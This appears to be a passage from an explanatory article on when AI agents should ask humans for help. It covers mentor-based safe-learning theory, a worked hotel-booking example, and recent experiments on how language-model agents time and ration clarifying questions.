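Suppose Rob is considering booking a hotel in a city Alice has never visited. If she has approved a booking in a very similar city, he goes ahead. If the only similar city is one where she refused, he asks, because her refusal is no evidence that booking is safe.

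Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each one. The total risk is at most the product of these two limits, and it goes to zero as T grows.

A longer horizon makes the test stricter. With n = 2, the familiarity distance is 0.16 for 100 rounds and 0.004 for a million. An agent with more rounds ahead has more chances to cause a catastrophe, so it must accept less risk in each.

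### When actions change what comes next

In this model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions permanently rule out some futures. The agent gets no resets and may never see the same state twice.

Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting point. Suppose one action leads to "Heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later step, and the other to "Hell", with a reward of 0. Over T steps, an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1. Some older definitions would count this agent as successful because they only compare its performance with the best possible from wherever it has ended up.

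The algorithm uses the same kind of familiarity test. Under similar conditions, including local generalization for the way actions change the state, the 2025 paper proves these bounds for the smooth case:

Expected regret: O(L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ))

Expected number of questions: O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Wⁿ]))

Total regret now grows, but more slowly than T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. The central step of the proof is that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the first model also stays close to the mentor's course in this one. If its total regret in the first model is at most R, it loses at most (T + 1)R in reward.

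With n = 2 and a million steps, the power of T alone gives an asking rate of 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the earlier paper. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations remains an open problem. Giving the agent examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

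If there is no mentor, the agent can sometimes decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that earns 0 if it abstains, but if it acts can gain at most 1 or lose any amount. They prove that an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm experiments only within a trusted region around situations where acting is known to help. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

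This trusted region grows with the horizon because losses add up in Liaw and Plaut's model, so a longer future can make up for a larger loss. The familiarity distance in the mentor model shrinks instead, because later successes can't make up for a catastrophe.

### Agents with an advisor and a long future

Kosoy's agent chooses among a finite number of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. It takes an action only if the advisor might also take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor decide. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best long-term action with some minimum probability, so it can be mediocre and the agent can learn to outperform it.

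The guarantee applies to discount factors close to 1. As the effective horizon H grows, the average loss per step falls as H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). An effective horizon 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the average loss to a tenth and requires ten times as many delegations.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption of a finite list. Its agent takes enough of its most probable world models to cover a fraction β of its belief, then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value under those two models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

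Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking goes to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent also probably never causes an event that has never happened before. For any such event, the agent can imagine a world identical to the real one except that all reward stops once the event occurs. No observation can rule out this world before the event, so an agent that still takes it seriously avoids the event or leaves the choice to the mentor. Designers don't need to define the catastrophe in advance, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it.

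This requires the agent to be very pessimistic. Suppose the agent initially assigns 1 per cent of its belief to the true model and 0.01 per cent to that model's doomed copy. The theorem then requires β to be at least 0.999999 for a 99 per cent guarantee. The calculations are also intractable, and the results don't establish how quickly the agent approaches the mentor's performance.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) models an agent that believes a large negative reward is possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments so that the agent can learn. Over T steps, the agent's regret against the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3).

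At step t, these random handovers start with probability t^(−1/3) and last ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. They have to be long because the benefit of a mentor's strategy may take many steps to appear. If γ is 0.9, a handover at the millionth step lasts about 23 steps, and the mentor is in control about 19 per cent of the time. If γ is 0.99, it lasts about 230 steps, and the mentor is in control about 70 per cent of the time. The mentor's share eventually goes to zero, but a farsighted agent needs far more of the mentor's time until then.

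### What the guarantees leave open for short horizons

All these results describe what happens as T grows or γ approaches 1. For a short horizon, the bounds can be too loose to be useful. For example, suppose Kosoy's agent has ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor that picks the best action at least 10 per cent of the time. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, the bound on the average loss stays above the maximum possible loss of 1 until the effective horizon exceeds about 32 million steps.

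An agent may be safe even without a guarantee. The algorithm in the 2024 paper always asks in its first round, because it has no earlier situation for comparison, so if T is 1, it asks about its only decision. Its threshold for asking depends on the total number of rounds, not on how many are left, so it doesn't ask less readily as the end approaches. Unlike Rob's calculations, the mentor models only count questions and don't subtract a penalty for them from the payoff, so they give no rule for weighing a mentor's time against a small risk in the last round.

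The definition of a trap also assumes a long horizon. Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 once and nothing afterwards, while another gives 1 at every step. The first is a trap in Kosoy's sense, but any agent with an effective horizon shorter than 3 does better by taking it and would gain nothing by asking how to avoid it.

### When consequences outlast the agent's work

An agent's last decision may affect someone for years. If the agent counts only the effects within its own horizon, it will ask too little.

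With one booking left and a question that costs 10, Rob still does better to book without asking, which is worth 10, while asking first is worth 8. Now suppose a stay enrols Alice in a hotel membership that she can't cancel. The membership does no harm if she likes the hotel, but if she doesn't, it has a lasting cost D, which she bears after Rob's job has ended.

The probability that Rob would be wrong to book is 0.4, so booking without asking is actually worth 10 − 0.4D. Asking first is still worth 8, because he then books only if she likes the hotel.

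| Lasting cost of a wrong booking, D | Book unasked | Ask first | Don't book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | −30 | 8 | 0 |

Rob should ask when D is more than 5. If the membership costs Alice 1 a month, he should ask about any membership longer than five months. If Rob ignores the lasting cost, he treats every case like the first row and books without asking. When D is 100, Alice loses 38 by this mistake.

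For a single booking, the corrected rule is to ask if

Δ + qD > c

where q is the probability that an unasked booking would be wrong. The formula applies as long as booking unasked is better than not booking, which here means D below 25. Beyond that, Rob's alternative to asking is to leave the hotel alone, so the gain from asking stays at 18 however large D becomes. If a question costs more than 18 and D is more than 25, he should neither ask nor book.

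The confident assistant, whose q is only 0.1, should ask when D is more than 95. If it is unsure of D, it can use the average. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a lasting loss of 1,000 averages 100, so it should ask.

Unreliable answers limit what asking can achieve. If Alice's answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, Rob still has a 0.02 probability of making a wrong booking after he asks. Asking once and following her answer is then worth 6.7 − 0.02D, so if D is above 335, he would do better not to book.

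These calculations require someone to include the lasting harm in the agent's objective. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes giving the agent an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, even if they aren't part of its current job. The size of the reward depends on a comparison with what would have happened under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

The starting point of the comparison can determine whether an agent has a reason to prevent a delayed side effect. Suppose Rob has to book the hotel, and the membership fees begin a month later, but he can cancel the membership after the stay. If he compares cancelling with doing nothing after the stay, the baseline includes the fees, so he has no incentive to prevent them. If he compares it with having done nothing since the start of the job, the fees count as an effect of his booking, and he has a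 reason to cancel. The paper therefore recommends starting the baseline at the beginning of the job.

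## When today's AI agents ask, and when they should

The assistant Rob is given the penalty for asking a question and the number of bookings that remain, but agents built on language models have to estimate both. These agents work by calling software tools, and one task can take a hundred actions, so an early misunderstanding can spoil a lot of work before anyone notices.

### How an answer loses value during a task

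Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They gave agents 84 task descriptions, each missing a piece of information, and supplied that piece after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. The agent couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether it noticed that something was missing. They did more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models have since superseded all four.

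The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are software repairs. A missing goal leaves the agent unsure what to produce, and a missing input leaves it unsure which file or data source to use.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
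|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10 per cent of the way through the task nearly doubled the success rate, but the benefit was gone by 70 per cent. It declined much faster than in the hotel example. With 70 per cent of his bookings left, Rob would still get 70 per cent of an answer's original value, whereas these agents got only about a quarter of the early gain (0.10 instead of 0.38) at the same point in their task.

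Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents need to clarify goals in the first tenth of a task, while clarifying inputs stays useful until about half-way. The MCP-Atlas figures barely support that contrast. By 30 per cent of the way through, the gain from an answer about inputs had fallen from 0.13 to 0.03, about the same proportional loss as for goals. Answers about inputs at the half-way point helped more clearly on SWE-Bench Pro. They also state in the abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro even answers at 90 per cent raised the success rate. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

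To explain why timing matters, the paper proposes a bound on the value of a late answer:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 40 per cent of them relied on a guess about which file to use, being told the right file can be worth at most 60 per cent of its original value. Clarifying the goal should lose value fastest, because almost everything an agent does depends on its goal.

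The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. But a coding agent can often rewrite its code, which may be why, on SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal that came 90 per cent of the way through the task still gave more than half the gain of an early one (0.25 instead of 0.40). The bound is more plausible for actions such as sending an email.

### How often models ask

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each, on tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through and Claude's 50 per cent.

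The paper's conclusion that no model asked at the best time relies on results pooled across benchmarks, but on TheAgentCompany itself, clarifying the goal at 10 per cent did not help (0.11 with the answer and 0.12 without), because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how much models differ than of how much they lost by asking late.

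The task descriptions came from a larger collection in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which has 285 variants made by removing information from well-specified tasks. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. On MCP-Atlas, this raised the success rates of five models by 21 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of runs and Claude in 73 per cent. Claude gained more than twice as much per question. But on software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs and gained 22 points, while Claude asked in 11 per cent and gained nothing.

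Pu and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would ask fewer questions if asking seemed more burdensome. They added notes about the user to its instructions and counted its questions over 300 runs.

| What the note told the model | Questions | Gain in task score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
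| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| The user is waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

The model asked less when the user's time seemed more valuable, as it should under the rule NΔ > c. But the notes included direct instructions about when to ask as well as descriptions of the user, so the model may simply have been following those instructions. The gains from asking diminished, from about 0.11 points per question between 124 and 186 questions to about 0.03 between 186 and 266.

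### Newer models and the price of attention

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. They measured the burden on the user in units of attention. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the user had already given the answer. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher measured burden more tiring 75 per cent of the time.

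Without a limit, the models asked 2.84 questions per session on average. Zhang and colleagues then capped the number.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Allowing a single question preserved about half the benefit. Questions beyond the third added 1.8 points of task reward (on a scale of 100) per unit of the user's attention, about half the overall average. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit is therefore better off with a limit of three. Telling models to ask sparingly worked less well than a limit, and reduced the attention used by only 16 per cent.

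GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions per session and gained 31.9 points, while the older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. A model that asks better questions has a larger Δ, so it should be allowed to ask more. When Zhang and colleagues valued a unit of attention at three points, the best limit was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the rest.

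Models can also ask too little, or ask about the wrong things. The shopping tasks withheld an average of about seven user requirements, and even with no limit on questions, the models uncovered only 31 per cent of them. More questions don't always help, either. In airline and retail tasks, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found the highest success rates at intermediate question limits. The paper suggests that redundant exchanges clutter the record the agent works from.

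### Whether models explore more when more rounds remain

These experiments varied when answers arrived, how burdensome they seemed and how many questions the agent could ask, but not how many later tasks an answer would help with. The closest tests of that come from games in which a model learns by trial and error, without asking anyone.

In the Horizon Task, a game used by psychologists, a player chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one free choice or six. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) focuses on the first free choice, when players in both versions have the same amount of information. Only players with six choices can use what they learn from it, so those who consider how many choices remain should be more willing to try the less familiar machine.

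*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) included this task in a set of tests for 35 models, all now old. Most of the well-known models, including GPT-4, scored higher than people but explored much less. They did well mainly by choosing whichever machine looked better so far. A high score in such a short game is therefore poor evidence that a model would explore enough over a long one.

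In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) told models exactly how many queries they had. In one task, the models searched a tree of hidden rewards in which some branches started well but didn't lead to high rewards. GPT-5's best find was worth 58 per cent of the maximum with 36 queries and 77 per cent with 60. A simple program that mixed exploring with following good leads reached 94 per cent with 36 queries. The models tended to pick a branch early and follow it to the end. Dividing the same number of queries among several independent attempts improved their results, although an ideal player would gain nothing from this.

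The number of queries in this test limits how much the model can learn, whereas N counts the later decisions that benefit from what it learns. The test still shows that models can use their rounds badly even when told how many they have. *UltraHorizon* (2025) found a similar weakness in long exploration tasks, where some models stopped too early if allowed to choose when to finish.

One reason may be that models are better at interpreting evidence than at choosing what to look for. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills using a game with four buttons. The player has 2 to 15 presses to find the one button that shows red 90 per cent of the time; the others show red 50 per cent of the time. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses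 from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Every model chose buttons less well than the human players. The best way to choose is the same however long the game lasts, so the experiment can't show whether models adapt their choices to its length.

A model's stated plans also don't establish whether it will explore. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with rarer or more novel choices.

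### What deployed agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which may explain part of this pattern. Complex tasks usually involve both more uncertainty and more remaining steps, so the data can't show whether Claude responds to the number of steps left. They also don't show whether it asked at the right moments. About half of its stops concerned what the user wanted: 35 per cent offered a choice between approaches and 13 per cent sought to clarify a vague request. Others were requests for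 test results, passwords or approval.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

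That approach works best when mistakes are reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, and the data cover only Anthropic's models.

### Searching, asking or carrying on

An agent that lacks information may be able to find it without asking, perhaps in old emails or purchase records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, worked out when it should search, ask, or get on with other parts of the task.

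In each period of the model, an agent can either search for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, which stays open until the person is free to answer. If the agent finds the information first, it withdraws the question.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that they do and that, if they do, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 21 per cent chance, and after four failures the chance is 4 per cent.

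For an agent with no other work to do, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when it asks, and the other determines when it gives up searching while it waits for a reply. It should keep searching during the wait as long as

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search

Suppose an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, a search costs 0.1 and the person is available half the time. The expected wait is two periods, so the agent should search as long as the chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3 per cent. It therefore gives up after five failures. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person, which the agent pays as soon as it submits the question:

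| Cost of interrupting | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If interrupting costs little, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits.

Having other work to do can make it better to ask sooner. Suppose that a single search would settle whether the records hold the answer, that the chance is 50 per cent, and that interrupting costs 1. With the other costs unchanged, the expected totals are:

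| Work left that doesn't need the answer | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work may as well search before asking a person. If it has a period of work left, searching first delays that work, whereas asking first lets the agent work while the person answers. The extra work raises the probability of the person having to answer from 50 to 75 per cent, even though the agent is behaving optimally. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

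The agents in this model never act on a guess. The experiments on late answers give a separate reason to ask early. An agent that guesses wrong wastes the work it does before it is corrected.

### Several agents sharing one person

People increasingly supervise several agents at once. Wang and colleagues cite usage data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose users assign tasks to agents running in parallel and step in when one needs help. Companies that deploy agents can account for this by adjusting when the agents ask for help. For example, when few staff are available, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to them.

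When several agents ask the same person questions, each question also delays the answers to the others. Suppose two agents cannot act until their questions are answered, and each period of delay reduces the value of one task by 4 and the other by 1. If the person is available half the time and answers the more urgent question first, the other agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person reduces the total value by 2.

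The best order for a person to answer agents' questions can change when another task arrives. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because A probably won't need the person. Giving each task a fixed priority score cannot produce both orders.

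Wang and colleagues propose a policy that adds up the delays each pair of tasks would cause one another. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it reduced total cost by 18 per cent on average compared with always asking about the most important task first. The reduction was 29 per cent compared with searching once and then asking, and 31 per cent compared with asking in random order.

Most of this saving comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking, not from coordinating the agents. A policy that planned for each agent as though it had the person to itself did only about 1 per cent worse than the coordinated one. Coordination saved more as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks it saved 12 per cent.

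These figures describe calculated policies, not how language models choose to behave. In a case study, the model gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks, but the policy decided when each agent searched, worked or asked. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination saved 11 per cent on average, though the saving varied greatly across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available, coordination saved little or nothing.

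### Which decisions count towards N

Sharing a person's attention raises the cost of a question, c, and sharing the answer raises N. None of the experiments above measured the effect of sharing answers, so what follows is inferred from the break-even rule, NΔ > c.

Within one task, the only steps that count are those that depend on the answer. A coding agent's goal affects nearly every step, while the location of one file may affect only two or three.

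Decisions in later conversations count toward the agent's horizon only if it can store the user's answer after a conversation ends. If it can, a question that isn't worth asking for one booking may be worth asking for a year of them. But any chance that the stored answer gets lost or goes out of date before those decisions shortens the effective horizon.

Some evidence suggests that remembering answers reduces the burden on users within a single session. Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already told them. The check reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13 per cent with little loss of reward. It removed 20 per cent of the least useful questions but only 5 per cent of the most useful.

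The benefit of asking could be much greater across sessions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Suppose a question about coding style takes two minutes to answer and would save 30 seconds of corrections per session. An agent that considers only the current session would never ask it, but asking saves time overall if the answer is used in more than four sessions, which a regular user might reach within days.

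Many copies of the same model can also work at once. Suppose Alice is organizing a conference, and a hundred copies of Rob each have to decide whether to book a guest into the same hotel. Her opinion of the hotel applies to every booking, and knowing it yields a gain of 8 each time. The table shows the total gain after subtracting the loss from asking questions.

| Cost of a question | Each copy decides alone | The copies share one answer |
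|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 questions, gain 300 | 1 question, gain 795 |
| 20 | No questions, gain 0 | 1 question, gain 780 |

Copies that decide alone whether to ask can ask far too much or far too little. If the penalty for a question is 5, each copy has reason to ask, and Alice answers the same question a hundred times. If the penalty is 20, no copy has enough to gain by itself, so none of them asks. The copies need to agree on which one asks, and the others need to wait for the reply before they book.

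Answers are less useful when the copies serve different people. If Alice's opinion of a hotel matches a colleague's 80 per cent of the time, Rob can treat her answer as an unreliable answer from the colleague. In the hotel example, her answer then adds 2.8 to the value of the colleague's booking instead of 8. It adds nothing if she and the colleague agree less than about 69 per cent of the time.

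When an assistant also counts other people's decisions, Alice spends her time on an answer that benefits strangers whose assistants reuse it. An assistant that serves only Alice should count those decisions only as far as she cares about them, and it would need her permission to pass on her answer. A company that runs assistants for thousands of people has reason to count all their decisions, so it could have each assistant ask more questions than its own user would want.
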